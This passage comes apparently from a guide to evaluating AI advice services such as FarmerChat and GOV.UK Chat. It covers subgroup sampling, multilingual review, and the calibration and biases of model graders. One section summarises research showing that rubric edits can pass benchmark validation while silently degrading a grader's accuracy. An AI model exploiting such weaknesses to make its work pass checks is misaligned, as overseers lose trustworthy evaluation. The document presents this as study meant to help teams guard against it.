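Women make up 35% of FarmerChat's users, and Digital Green has found them harder to recruit than men. Its interviews suggest that low trust makes women cautious in a male-dominated sector. Redesigning the product to show women that it was credible and relevant helped more than spending more on recruitment. The post doesn't report how many women took part, or whether they distrusted the advice, the app or the people promoting it, which would each call for a different change. CGAP's *Beyond chat AI powered advice for women farmers* adds that some women may not know what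 chatbots can do or may doubt their own ability to use one.

Women who do use FarmerChat seem to like it. Kenyan women gave it high net promoter scores (the share of people very likely to recommend a product, 9 or 10 out of 10, minus the share unlikely to, 0–6). CGAP reports that women in Kenya, India and Nigeria sent an average of 11.41 messages, compared with 9.75 for men. This could mean that women found the service more useful or needed more attempts to get an answer.

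Neither figure includes women who didn't use the app. If distrust keeps the most skeptical women from installing it, a survey of users will make the product look better suited to women than it is. To learn what answers those women would find credible, the team has to talk to people who never signed up or who left after one question.

### The four levels of evaluation

The *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* sorts measures of recall, sign-ups, trust and harvests into four levels. The Center for Global Development published the 2026 policy brief with the Agency Fund, a nonprofit funder, and the research organization IDinsight. The table lists the brief's minimum for each level next to what Digital Green has done.

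| Level | Question | Minimum evaluation | FarmerChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the system perform as intended? | 30–50 reference items, two or three rubrics, a safety measure, thresholds for release, expert review | Recall on farming facts |
| Product | Do people use it and come back? | Automatic logs, first use, repeat use, talks with users, an A/B test | A shorter registration raised completed sign-ups by 21% |
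| User | Does it change what people think, feel or do? | One outcome that matters for decisions, a warning sign of harm, a short survey, a check outside the app | About seven in ten surveyed Kenyan users said they had acted on advice |
| Impact | Does it improve their lives? | A comparison group, a large enough sample, controlled versions, cost data | Randomized trials under way |

"Model" here means the whole system, including its documents and software, so the first level is broader than the model-level evaluation that van der Maden and colleagues described. Under the brief, one person can fill several roles. A small team could begin with 40 questions in a spreadsheet, an afternoon of a local agronomist's time, and a rule against releasing any version that recommends a banned product.

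The levels build on one another, since people are unlikely to keep using a product that gives bad answers. But a high score at one level can be misleading about the next. In an earlier version of the Playbook, described in The Agency Fund's *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector*, the second level measured whether the product facilitated "meaningful interactions". It now measures engagement and retention, which are easier to count. By those measures, the product would appear to have failed a farmer who gets a clear answer about aphids and doesn't come back until the next season. FarmerChat users who opened visual stories had longer sessions, but according to the think-tank post, this might reflect confusion.

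Interviews with builders in *How AI evaluation works in practice* (Fuletra and You, 2026) show how much the definition of quality depends on the user. RightWalk Foundation helps people in India use a government apprenticeship portal, so it looks at whether they complete the process with less trouble. Pinky Promise, a reproductive health service for women, tracks whether patients take their medication and whether their symptoms go away. Intelehealth builds a tool for doctors who treat patients remotely, and looks at how much the doctors edit or override its suggestions.

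Each measure suits its users but can mislead in its own way. An applicant can complete the forms for an unsuitable apprenticeship. Symptoms sometimes clear up without help. Doctors may make few edits because Intelehealth's suggestions are good, or because they are busy and accept even wrong ones, as the Los Angeles caseworkers sometimes did.

Fuletra and You also found that teams seldom worked through the levels in order. They started with whatever could make the project fail, which for some was safety and for others whether anyone would use it. That is sensible when a prototype is easy to withdraw, but less so for advice on pesticides or medication, where a bad answer could harm the first users.

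### What an average hides

Suppose 95% of users get acceptable answers 91.6% of the time, while the other 5%, who speak a less common language, get them 60% of the time. If everyone asks equally often, the overall rate is 0.95 × 91.6% + 0.05 × 60% ≈ 90%. A team that requires 90% of answers to be acceptable would release the product, even though 40% of the smaller group's answers are unacceptable. In a service the size of FarmerChat, 5% of users would be 80,000 people.

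A revision can make things worse for them while the average improves:

| | Larger group (95%) | Smaller group (5%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 91.6% | 60% | 90.0% |
| After | 92.6% | 45% | 90.2% |

The average also rises if the badly served users stop using the product. If half of the smaller group leaves before any revision, the overall rate rises from 90.0% to 90.8%, although no answer has changed.

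The remedy is to report results separately for each group, which takes more data than many teams expect. A random sample of 100 replies would contain about five from the smaller group. If three of the five were acceptable, the true rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 88%. By the formula from Rudd and colleagues, estimating a rate near 60% takes about 93 replies from that group to get within 10 percentage points, and about 369 to get within 5. A random sample would need some 1,860 replies to include 93 from the smaller group, so stratified sampling, which samples each group separately, requires far fewer replies.

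The Playbook's minimum has a gap. By the same arithmetic, a reference set of 50 representative questions would include two or three from the smaller group. The brief calls for "diverse" interactions at the first level, but it doesn't call for samples large enough to analyze groups such as women or people in a particular region until the fourth. By the time a team reaches that level, it may have been optimizing for the majority for a year or more.

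Surveys have the same problem. According to 60 Decibels' *Lean Data Insights For Digital Green* (2025), 28% of the 450 Kenyan farmers interviewed for its FarmerChat study were female. A sample of about 126 women can estimate a percentage to within about 9 points, compared with about 5 for the men. Splitting the women further by language or schooling would leave very small groups.

Teams should choose a few groups in advance where they have some reason to expect trouble, rather than test every group they can think of. If a team compares 20 groups that are really all alike, using the usual 5% significance level for each, it has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. For FarmerChat, the groups might be defined by language, voice or text, gender, and main crop. Any surprising result then needs checking on new conversations.

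The team also has to know which group each user belongs to. The trace usually records language and channel, but not gender or schooling unless someone asks the user. Adding these questions to the registration form would make it longer and drive some people away, as Digital Green's sign-up results suggest. A reasonable compromise is to ask a few hundred randomly chosen users and explain why, which also collects less personal data.

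### Reviewing languages the team does not speak

Collis and colleagues describe a Hindi error that an English-speaking reviewer would probably miss. The software transcribed "mushraum", a Hindi pronunciation of "mushroom", as "machchharon", which the translation model turned into "mosquitoes". A reviewer who reads only the English part of the trace sees a sensible answer to a question about mosquitoes and passes the reply. The reviewer would have to hear the recording to know that the farmer grows mushrooms.

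Reviewers therefore need the original recording and the spoken reply as well as the English text in between. A native speaker who knows farming can check each step and note the first one that failed. Someone who speaks only standard Hindi may not be able to do this, because farmers use local names for crops and pests. Digital Green and its partners collect and label speech from varied users so that the software learns these terms.

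Testing each part of a product separately isn't enough. For Gikuyu, a Kenyan language, Digital Green and two partners recorded 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers, validated 76 of them, and trained the best speech recognition then available for the language. When they added machine translation, the results were much worse. Gikuyu has no single standard spelling, and the translation models gave substantially different results depending on which accent marks the transcript used. A test that compares transcriptions with a single reference spelling can also mark a good one as wrong.

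Translating an English test set saves money, but speakers of the other language may not ask those questions or use those words. Precision Development's *Evaluating AI for learning a framework* describes HealthPariksha, a framework for testing medical chatbots that used questions from Indian patients in English and several local languages and had experts review the answers. If a team can't find even two competent reviewers for a language, it can't claim to know how well the product works in that language. It might then offer fewer topics in that language or pass difficult questions to a person.

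### When experts and users want different things

In a separate test, agronomists in Kenya and India rated several models' answers to 114 English questions and gave very high marks for qualities including correctness, relevance and intelligibility. In the survey of the five services, however, 33% of farmers said the information was not easy to understand, and those with less schooling were more likely to say so. The two groups judged different answers, so the results don't directly conflict, but an agronomist is a poor judge of what a farmer will find clear. The problem is probably worse among farmers in general, since 30% of those surveyed had a degree or other higher qualification. An earlier paper, *Farmer.Chat* (2024), reported that women and farmers with low literacy found the service easy to use, but people can find an app easy to use without understanding its advice.

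Agronomists and farmers are likely to disagree about how complete a reply should be. Fine-tuning raised recall partly by making replies longer, with about 40% more facts in each. Four agronomists preferred the fine-tuned model's replies in 203 of 308 blind comparisons. FarmerChat's instructions specify replies of 150 to 300 words, which take one to two minutes to listen to, and a farmer on the phone can't skim back to find the dose. But the main reason farmers gave for not recommending the services was that the information was incomplete or not relevant enough. They may want more about their own fields and less about everything else, and a count of matched facts doesn't measure that.

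Advice that experts approve of can be useless to the person who gets it. Digital Green's scoring instructions reward replies that tell farmers to consult a local expert, and give full marks for safety to a sample reply that ends by recommending the extension officer, a government farm adviser. Many developing regions have more than 1,000 farmers for each of these officers. A reviewer would see the recommendation as responsible, but it doesn't help a farmer who has never managed to reach the officer.

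Users should therefore help write the criteria for clarity, relevance and whether advice is practical. Like EvalGen's users, farmers will probably need examples to react to, so the team can play them real replies and ask what they would do next. If several would go looking for a product they can't buy, the team can add a criterion that replies must offer a safe alternative that costs little or nothing, if one exists. These sessions need to include people with little schooling and women who don't trust the product, because the farmers who are easiest to recruit are probably the ones it already serves well.

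Experts should still decide which doses are correct, which products are banned and which warnings are required. A farmer can't tell from a fluent reply that 5 ml of the insecticide imidacloprid per liter of water is ten times the recommended amount, and might be satisfied with the reply until the crop suffered. Some of the people at risk aren't users. For example, the rule against harvesting rice within 14 days of spraying protects whoever eats it. The builders Fuletra and You interviewed complained that expert review was slow and costly, but considered it unavoidable in medicine and law.

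This gives experts a veto over unsafe advice and leaves users to judge whether the safe version works for them. Suppose agronomists approve "0.5 ml per liter", but three out of ten farmers who hear it measure out 5 ml. The reply needs revising even though the experts approved it, and it still has to include the dose. The team could try "7.5 ml for a full 15-liter sprayer", have an agronomist check the arithmetic, and ask another ten farmers to measure it.

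## When can a language model do the grading?

When a team rewords its system prompt, any of the product's answers may change, and human experts don't have time to regrade them all. A model grader, often called LLM-as-a-judge, is a language model instructed to grade another model's outputs. It can grade thousands of replies overnight, but it makes mistakes, so its scores are only useful if the team knows how often it grades too high or too low.

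### Building the grader

Ordinary code should do as much of the checking as possible. If an assistant is supposed to save a new contact, a program can check that the database contains exactly one matching record. *AI Evals* reserves model graders for failures that require judgment to detect and that persist after the team has fixed the prompt, because each grader needs over 100 human-graded examples and weekly maintenance.

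Husain and Shankar consider it the most common mistake to ask one grader to catch many kinds of error. They build a separate grader for each failure type. A grader for the Indiana chatbot's savings criterion might look like this:

| Part of the prompt | Content |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The reply gives the savings limit for the user's household, or both limits if the conversation doesn't show which applies |
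| Context | The conversation so far, the reply, and the manual's current limits |
| Graded examples | Fail: gives only the $3,000 limit to a user whose husband is 67. Pass: gives both limits to a user who hasn't mentioned anyone's age |
| Verdict | A sentence of reasons, then pass, fail or unknown |

The grader needs the earlier messages because the husband's age may be in one of them, and it needs the limits so that it doesn't rely on what it learned in training. It doesn't need the rest of the manual. Irrelevant material can make a grader worse, so Husain and Shankar suggest removing one piece of context at a time and checking whether its agreement with the human grades changes.

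A person should write the criterion, or at least revise it. *RubricBench* (2026), a test built on 1,147 pairs of replies, found that criteria written by even the best models were considerably worse than those written by people. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends letting the grader answer "unknown" when it lacks evidence. A person can grade those replies. The team should report how many there are, since leaving them out would make the grader look more reliable than it is.

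A grader's reasons help a team work out why it disagreed with a person, but they are poor evidence that its verdict is right, because the reasons for a wrong verdict are usually convincing too. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve graders, none newer than GPT-5, on 2,205 pairs of replies that people had compared in seven languages. It then showed people some of the graders' reasons without the replies. When the grader had chosen wrongly, its reasons pointed to its own verdict 87% of the time and to the correct one only 2% of the time.

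The same study casts some doubt on the advice to use one grader per criterion. Judging each criterion separately barely changed agreement with people when the graders gave only verdicts, and slightly lowered it when they also gave reasons. But the criteria were broad, such as "naturalness", and nobody had tuned the graders on human-graded examples, so the result may not apply to a narrow check like the one on savings. A team can easily try both arrangements on its own examples.

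### Checking it against human grades

*AI Evals* recommends 100 to 200 human-graded examples for each failure type, divided into three sets. With 200 examples, about 30 would be available to include in the grader's prompt. The team would run the grader on another 85, read the cases where it disagreed with the human, and revise the prompt. The team would save the last 85 to test the finished prompt, because a prompt revised against the second set will look better on that set than on new replies.

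Disagreements can have causes other than the prompt. The grader may lack a document that the human had, or the human may have made a mistake. Husain and Shankar recommend inspecting a few disagreements before using software that rewrites prompts automatically, because such software would also try to match the human's wrong grades.

Plain accuracy is a misleading measure when failures are rare. If 20 of 1,000 replies are bad, a grader that passes everything is 98% accurate and catches none of them. The team should instead report two figures:

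- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good responses that the grader passes.
- The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of bad responses that it rejects.

*AI Evals* swaps these names because it counts a failure as a "positive". By the definitions here, EvalGen's checks on product descriptions had a TNR of 0.73 and a TPR of 0.61. A single agreement rate, such as the 80.6% between Vals AI's grader and SNAP experts, doesn't show whether the grader was too lenient or too strict.

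Estimating both rates reliably takes enough examples, and Husain and Shankar suggest 30 to 50 good and 30 to 50 bad replies in each of the tuning and final sets. Samples of that size still leave a lot of uncertainty. If a grader rejects 34 of 42 bad replies, its TNR is 81%, but the true figure could be from 67% to 90%.

### Correcting the pass rate

Suppose the savings grader has a TPR of 0.98 and a TNR of 0.60, and it passes 90% of last week's replies. Those passes include most of the good replies and 40% of the bad ones. If θ is the true pass rate, then:

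observed pass rate = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × (1 − TNR)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1) = (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.60 − 1) ≈ 0.86

About 14% of the replies are bad, although the grader rejected only 10%. In a batch of 1,000, 138 replies would be bad, and the grader would catch 83 of them and pass 55. It would also reject 17 good ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that the formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

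The error can also go the other way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect grader makes bad products look better and good products look worse. With this grader, the raw score is too high when the true pass rate is below about 95% and too low when it is above that.

The correction assumes that the human grades are right, that the grader does better than chance (TPR + TNR above 1), and that both rates are the same on live replies as in the test. The proportion of good replies can differ, so a team can test on equal numbers of good and bad replies even though most live replies are good. But the bad replies in the test need to resemble the bad replies in use. If the team took them all from complaints, their faults may be unusually obvious. The TNR on live replies would then be lower than 0.60, and the true pass rate lower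 than 86%.

The corrected figure is also much less certain than the raw one. With 1,000 replies, the raw 90% has a margin of about plus or minus 2 points. If the team measured the two rates on 50 good and 50 bad replies, the confidence interval that Lee and colleagues recommend runs from about 79% to 98%. Grading another 150 good replies would narrow it to roughly 81–92%, while grading another 150 bad ones would barely change it. This is because most of the replies are good, so a small error in the TPR affects many more of them than the same error in the other rate.

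Lee and colleagues also show that, in this example, the team would do better to skip the grader and have people grade a random sample. If people graded 100 random replies and passed 86, the interval would be about 78% to 91%, which is narrower than the team would get by using the grader with 100 human grades. Human grading alone also did better than all seven model graders the researchers tried on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two anonymous chatbots gave the better answer. Some graders, including Claude Opus 4.6, came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough that using it as a grader worked better than human grading alone.

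A team that only wants to know this month's pass rate should consider having people grade a sample. A model grader is more useful when the team wants to check many versions or find individual replies that need attention.

### When the corrected comparison points the wrong way

Measuring a grader's TPR and TNR once and applying them to every later version of the product saves work, but it is risky because a grader can be much better at spotting one model's mistakes than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which two graders assessed answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw grades from one grader, Mistral Large, showed it 12.7 points behind. Correcting those grades with a single shared TPR and TNR widened the apparent gap to 33 points, with a confidence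 interval that excluded any lead for Gemma.

The correction made the error bigger because it divides by TPR + TNR − 1 (Youden's J). For Mistral Large, J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which means its grading of Gemma was barely better than guessing. Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but gave an interval from −64 to +53 points. Another method, which adjusts the average human grade instead of dividing by J, correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 15 points.

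Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values. If the difference is large, the team can't use the same correction for both models. But a small difference doesn't guarantee that a shared correction will work. On math questions, the two models were almost exactly tied and the difference in J could have been zero, yet using the shared correction still led to the conclusion that Qwen was better.

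### How a better-looking rubric made a grader worse

Reviewers' criteria change as they read outputs, so the grader's instructions will need editing too. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an edit could pass the usual checks and still make a grader worse. They call this effect rubric-induced preference drift. A version of the work appears on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, as *When Rubrics Backfire*.

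The graders chose the better of two replies, using a rubric for either helpfulness or harmlessness. For each test, the researchers took two collections of replies that people had already compared. One was the benchmark, which a team would use to check an edited rubric. The other was the target domain, the conversations where the team would rely on the grader. A program repeatedly rewrote the rubric and kept versions that did at least as well as the original on held-out benchmark examples. It then chose the one of these that did worst on target examples. The final scores came from 1,000 new pairs in each collection.

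In the worst case, a harmlessness rubric's accuracy in the target domain fell from 82.6% to 54.7%, where random guessing would get 50%, even though its benchmark accuracy rose slightly, from 68.6% to 70.6%. The abstracts report this drop of 27.9 percentage points as "up to 27.9%". The largest drop for a helpfulness rubric was 9.5 points.

In blind comparisons, both people and models tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals. One edited rubric gave the grader a sensible-sounding instruction to favor replies that avoided engaging with a harmful premise. But when the question was "Do you cheat when playing games?", the grader switched from the reply people had preferred, which explained why cheating is unfair, to a bare denial.

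Ordinary validation missed the problem because it checked the total score on one benchmark. That score can stay steady when an edit fixes as many verdicts as it breaks, or when the benchmark contains few cases where the new emphasis matters. Standard safeguards gave limited protection. In the worst case, adding correctly graded examples to the prompt reduced the drop to 25.3 points, and a majority vote of three models reduced it to 25.7. Requiring good results on a second benchmark didn't help in the worst case, but it cut the 9.5-point drop to 4.3.

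The 27.9 points came from a deliberate search for harmful edits, using examples from the target domain, so a team shouldn't expect a change that large from a normal revision. The study's simpler comparisons are a better guide. Random rewrites lowered the main grader's target accuracy by 2 to 5 points. When rewrites were aimed only at doing well on the benchmark, the effects ranged from a 5-point fall to a 2-point rise. Even these figures probably overstate the harm, because the researchers still chose the candidates that did worst on the target. Still, a few points is as large as many of the improvements a product team hopes to detect.

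A team that edits the Indiana chatbot's tone rubric after reading savings questions should also test the new rubric on replies about lost cards and denied applications, and on replies to users in distress. The team should read the replies whose verdicts changed, even if the overall score stayed the same.

### Order, length and the grader's own writing

Graders that compare two replies can be influenced by which one comes first. In the *PRIMEAPE* tests, graders saw each pair in both orders. They chose whichever reply came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 4.2%. The better graders were much more consistent, with Claude Sonnet 4 keeping its verdict after the swap 87% of the time, compared with 31% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model.

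More recent models also vary in how much they favor one position. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 graders, the newest from March 2026. One position won about 58% of the time with GPT-5.4 and almost exactly half the time with Claude Opus 4.6. Repeating the same test doesn't reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B, for example, gave nearly identical verdicts on every run, yet one position won 69% of the time.

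The usual remedy for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders, but *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that this lowered the accuracy of three models by 6.5 to 11.1 points on deliberately tricky pairs. Grading each reply pass or fail on its own avoids the bias, since there is no second reply to compare.

Studies disagree on whether model graders favor longer replies. Mikhailov and colleagues found that graders chose the longer reply 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for people judging the same pairs. For overall quality, the gap grew to 9 points when one reply was at least twice as long as the other. Norman and colleagues found almost no relationship between length and verdicts. That is hard to reconcile with people's preference for longer replies, and the researchers warn against generalizing from their one prompt. *Judging the Judges* found that Gemini and Llama models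 favored padded replies while Claude slightly preferred shorter ones, which may explain part of the disagreement. A team can test its own grader by adding a few polite but empty sentences to replies that failed and checking that the verdicts stay the same.

Models also tend to overrate their own writing. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that GPT-5 gave its own answers about 4 extra points out of 100 on HealthBench, the medical benchmark. The effect was relatively small for criteria that are easier to verify, such as whether a reply followed instructions. In *PRIMEAPE*, nine of twelve pairings of a grader with a related model showed a bias of 5 to 11 points, though one Llama model scored its own replies slightly lower. This bias matters most when a team chooses between models from different companies, because a 4-point advantage could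 decide the result.

### How close do current models come to experts?

Norman and colleagues compared graders with human experts on MT-Bench, a set of general questions with pairs of chatbot answers. They also used JudgeBench, where the labels reflect whether an answer is objectively correct. The table shows kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance.

| Grader | Released | Agreement with experts' preferences | Agreement on correctness |
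|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.49 | 0.88 |

Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, OpenAI's models became much better at recognizing correct answers but hardly any better at predicting which answer experts would prefer. Experts also disagree with each other (the HealthBench physicians' kappa was about 0.36, on a different task), which may limit how high any grader can score. The newest models' scores are probably too low, because the researchers switched off the built-in reasoning of several, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Since the questions are general, the results don't show how well these models would match clinicians or benefits caseworkers in their own fields.

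Norman and colleagues also warn that raw agreement makes graders look too good. Graders matched about 80% to 85% of the experts' choices on MT-Bench, but kappa was 34 to 41 points lower. Chance agreement can't explain the whole gap, although they say it does. If three verdicts are equally likely, 85% agreement should give a kappa of 0.78, not 0.48. The raw figure leaves out pairs that the experts considered tied, and if kappa includes them, ties would explain much of the gap. In *PRIMEAPE*, graders called far fewer ties than people did, which would fit this explanation.

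### How much grading should a model do?

Low cost is a strong argument for using model graders widely. Suppose a team has 300 reference questions with seven criteria each. Grading every answer takes 2,100 judgments, or 35 hours of an expert's time at a minute each. If each judgment requires reading 3,000 tokens (pieces of words), Claude Opus 4.6 could read everything for about $32 at its April 2026 price, plus a little for writing the verdicts. At that price, the team can test every change instead of only the large ones and check thousands of live replies, including those from small groups that a human sample would barely cover.

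The main argument against using a language model as a grader is that it may share the blind spots of the model it grades. If the chatbot misses Indiana's savings limit, a grader built on the same model may miss it too and pass the wrong answer. *AI Evals* considers it usually acceptable to use the same model for both jobs, because checking one narrow requirement is a different task from answering the user, and testing against human grades would reveal a serious problem. This is reasonable if the grader is given the manual's limits, but much less convincing for a broad question like whether the advice was good, where the grader has to rely on its own judgment.

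Using another company's model may not help much. The five best graders in *PRIMEAPE* agreed with each other (kappa 0.46) more than with people (kappa 0.28). When one grader was wrong, another was also wrong 69% of the time. Graders from the same family agreed about as much as graders from different families, and a majority vote of the five did slightly worse than the best one alone. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels, since only one person labeled each comparison before a colleague reviewed it, but a panel of models still isn't a substitute for independent reviewers.

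A grader also misses failures that the team's criteria don't cover. For example, a grader that checks only whether a reply about savings gives the right limit will pass one that also insults the user. Only people reading traces will notice such failures.

Model graders therefore work best for narrow requirements that the team has already defined, where the prompt contains the evidence and the team has measured both rates. They can also sort replies for human review when failures are serious, as long as people keep checking some of the replies that pass. They shouldn't decide questions that experts disagree on, such as whether a chatbot should challenge a delusion.

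### When human grades must be refreshed

Whether the team needs new human grades depends on what has changed.

| Change | What the team needs to do |
|---|---|
| The grader's model or prompt | Rerun it on replies that people have already graded |
| The product's model, or a major change to its prompt | Have people grade a sample of the new replies |
| The wording of a criterion | Have people regrade the examples it affects |
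| New users, topics or languages | Have people grade examples from the new group |

A team that changes its grader can test the new one against the old human grades, because the replies are the same. After changing the product, the team needs human grades for the new replies, since the product's new mistakes may be harder for the grader to spot, as Gemma's were in biology. The team also needs a new final test set once it has repeatedly used the old one to choose between graders.

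Using a model to grade replies in a new language calls for particular caution. In *PRIMEAPE*, three model graders matched people's safety judgments in Yoruba only 6% of the time, because the graders almost always called one reply safer, while people usually saw no difference. An average across languages would have hidden this disagreement.

Sometimes the grader changes because the provider has updated the model behind it. Rerunning the grader on a fixed set of human-graded replies every week or so will reveal large changes. *AI Evals* also recommends reviewing at least 100 fresh traces in each cycle, typically every two to four weeks.

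Those reviews need to include replies that the grader passed. If people read only the rejected ones, they will find its false alarms but not the failures it missed. In the savings example, about 6% of the passed replies were bad, so a reviewer who read 50 of them would expect to find about three.

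## How are instructions and source documents revised?

When reviewers or graders reject a reply, the team has to find out which part of the product caused the failure. Otherwise, it is left with findings it can't act on, a problem known as the results-actionability gap. Adding a line to the system prompt won't fix a failure caused by a missing page or a poor search.

### Locating the fault

Suppose the Indiana SNAP chatbot tells a user whose husband is 67 that the savings limit is $3,000, when it is $4,500. A team can test for the four most likely causes in order.

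| Possible cause | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is missing from the documents | Search the manual by hand for the $4,500 limit | Add the fact, or have the chatbot say it can't answer |
| Retrieval missed it | If the manual has the fact, look for that passage in the trace | Improve the search or the way the documents are split |
| The model ignored it | If the passage is in the trace, ask again with only that passage. A correct answer suggests that other passages got in the way | Pass the model fewer passages, or put the best ones first |
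| The instruction is unclear | If the answer is still wrong, replace the system prompt with one plain request. A correct answer now points to the prompt | Rewrite the instruction |

If the model fails even the last test, the passage may be badly written or the model may be too weak. The team should run each test several times, because one correct answer could be luck.

After a retrieval failure, testing the model with the right passage can also show whether there is a second fault to fix. If the model then answers correctly, better retrieval should be enough. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) analyzed 2,588 failures in which small models had received a passage containing the answer. Of the largest model's failures, 61% were text unrelated to the passage and 24% were refusals. The models behind most commercial products are much larger and probably make fewer such mistakes.

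When the model writes its own search queries, a poor query may cause a retrieval failure. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) attributes the failure to the search system only if the query named the right subject and was specific enough to have a fair chance of succeeding. A search for "SNAP savings limit" might not be specific enough, because it leaves out the husband's age.

Failed retrieval can cause most of a system's wrong answers. In the system tested for *Graph Topology Meets Energy-Driven Pathfinding* (2026), 149 of 200 wrong answers (74.5%) occurred because the first search found no document with the evidence. The paper introduces a method for a later step, and attributing errors to the first search makes that method look better. The share could also be very different in another product.

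Retrieving more passages doesn't always improve answers. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that retrieving more made the right passage more likely to be included, but answers were best at a moderate number of passages and got worse beyond that.

Some correct replies also hide a fault. *RAG-X* (2026), which examines medical question answering, has a category for "lucky guesses", where retrieval fails but the model answers correctly, for instance from what it learned in training. If the Indiana chatbot gets the limit right this way, it may keep giving the old figure after the state changes the rule and the team updates the manual. Reviewers who look only at wrong answers won't notice the retrieval failure until then.

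### GOV.UK Chat from prototype to launch

GOV.UK Chat answers questions using the guidance on gov.uk, the British government's website. The Government Digital Service (GDS) built the first prototype in July 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and invited 1,000 people to try it. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (GDS, 2024) reports that experts found the answers not accurate enough for a government site. The system could not answer some questions because it processed whole pages, and some were too long for the model. In a few cases it made things up, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions.

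According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the team defined six criteria: groundedness (the reply strictly follows the retrieved guidance), relevance and answer rate, factual accuracy, factual completeness, reliability, and reputational safety. With each revision, the team aimed to improve performance on at least one criterion without making it worse on any other.

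To evaluate revisions, GDS runs automated tests on sets of questions that each have an "ideal answer", and model graders score the responses for qualities such as factual precision and recall. Other tests check one part of the system at a time, for example whether it sorts messages into the right categories. Content designers and subject experts also review conversations by hand, and outside specialists try to make the chatbot produce responses it shouldn't. In live use, software flags possible safety and quality problems for a person to check.

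The revisions fall into five areas:

| Area | What GDS changed | What the change was meant to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Filtered out unsuitable pages and split the rest by heading | Long pages, outdated guidance, personal data |
| Retrieval | Searched by meaning, then favored more current and relevant types of document | Questions worded differently from the page |
| Question routing | Had the model choose how to respond to greetings, requests for advice and ordinary questions | Replies to requests outside the product's scope |
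| System prompt | Told the model to answer only from the guidance and cite it, in a fixed format | Unsupported facts and invented links |
| Guardrails | Checked questions before the model answers and replies before the user sees them | Harmful requests and inappropriate replies |

DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record from October 2025, says that filtering reduced the content from more than 700,000 pages to about 100,000. The system splits the remaining pages into roughly 700,000 passages. Each passage keeps the headings above it, so it is clear which service a sentence about fees refers to.

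Two other changes dealt with questions the chatbot couldn't fully answer. In the first public pilot, some users got no answer because of how they had phrased the question, so GDS let the chatbot ask a clarifying question. Kowalczyk's separate analysis of government chat logs, *'Active listening' for chat interfaces*, supports this change. It found that a system that answers immediately can misread what the user needs and include redundant information. The second change lets the chatbot give a partial answer from the available guidance when gov.uk doesn't cover the whole question, and point to the most relevant pages.

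The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the pilots. In the first, on the web, 10,136 users asked 23,838 questions, and reviewers scored 1,084 question-answer pairs by hand. In the second, in the GOV.UK phone app in 2025, 641 users asked 2,670 questions over four weeks, and the team reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions within the product's scope.

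The Government Digital Service (GDS) released the chatbot to all app users on March 26, 2026, without publicity, and launched it officially on May 14. By then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (GDS, 2026) says that performance matched the recent pilot. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users at the time. Only about 1.4% of them had therefore tried the chatbot, and those who found it without publicity may not be typical. In August, *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (GDS, 2026) still called it experimental. The next planned improvement was to help people ask their first question.

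### What the 90% accuracy figure means

GDS reports that accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90% by March 2026. Assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published gov.uk content. GDS says that the answers they reject are often correct but incomplete, so 90% accuracy doesn't mean that one answer in ten is false. But GDS doesn't publish how many of the rejected answers were false and how many were incomplete. That breakdown matters more than the overall accuracy rate to someone deciding whether to rely on an answer.

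The chatbot answers 88% of in-scope questions. If the 90% accuracy figure applies only to questions it answers, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90). A change that raises one figure can lower the other. Suppose one version answers 80 of 100 questions, 74 of them accurately, and another answers 88, 79 of them accurately. The second version gives five more accurate answers, but it also gives nine inaccurate answers instead of six, and its accuracy is about 90% instead of 92.5%. Partial answers can also lower accuracy while raising the answer rate, because they may count as inaccurate.

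It is unclear how much of the improvement from 76% to 90% came from the revisions. GDS credits both its data scientists and advances in the underlying models. The 2023 prototype used GPT-3.5, while the 2025 app pilot used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. To separate the two effects, the team could run the old search and prompts with the new model on the same questions. If that combination scored 85%, the new model alone would account for nine of the 14 points. GDS hasn't reported such a test or said whether both scores come from the same questions.

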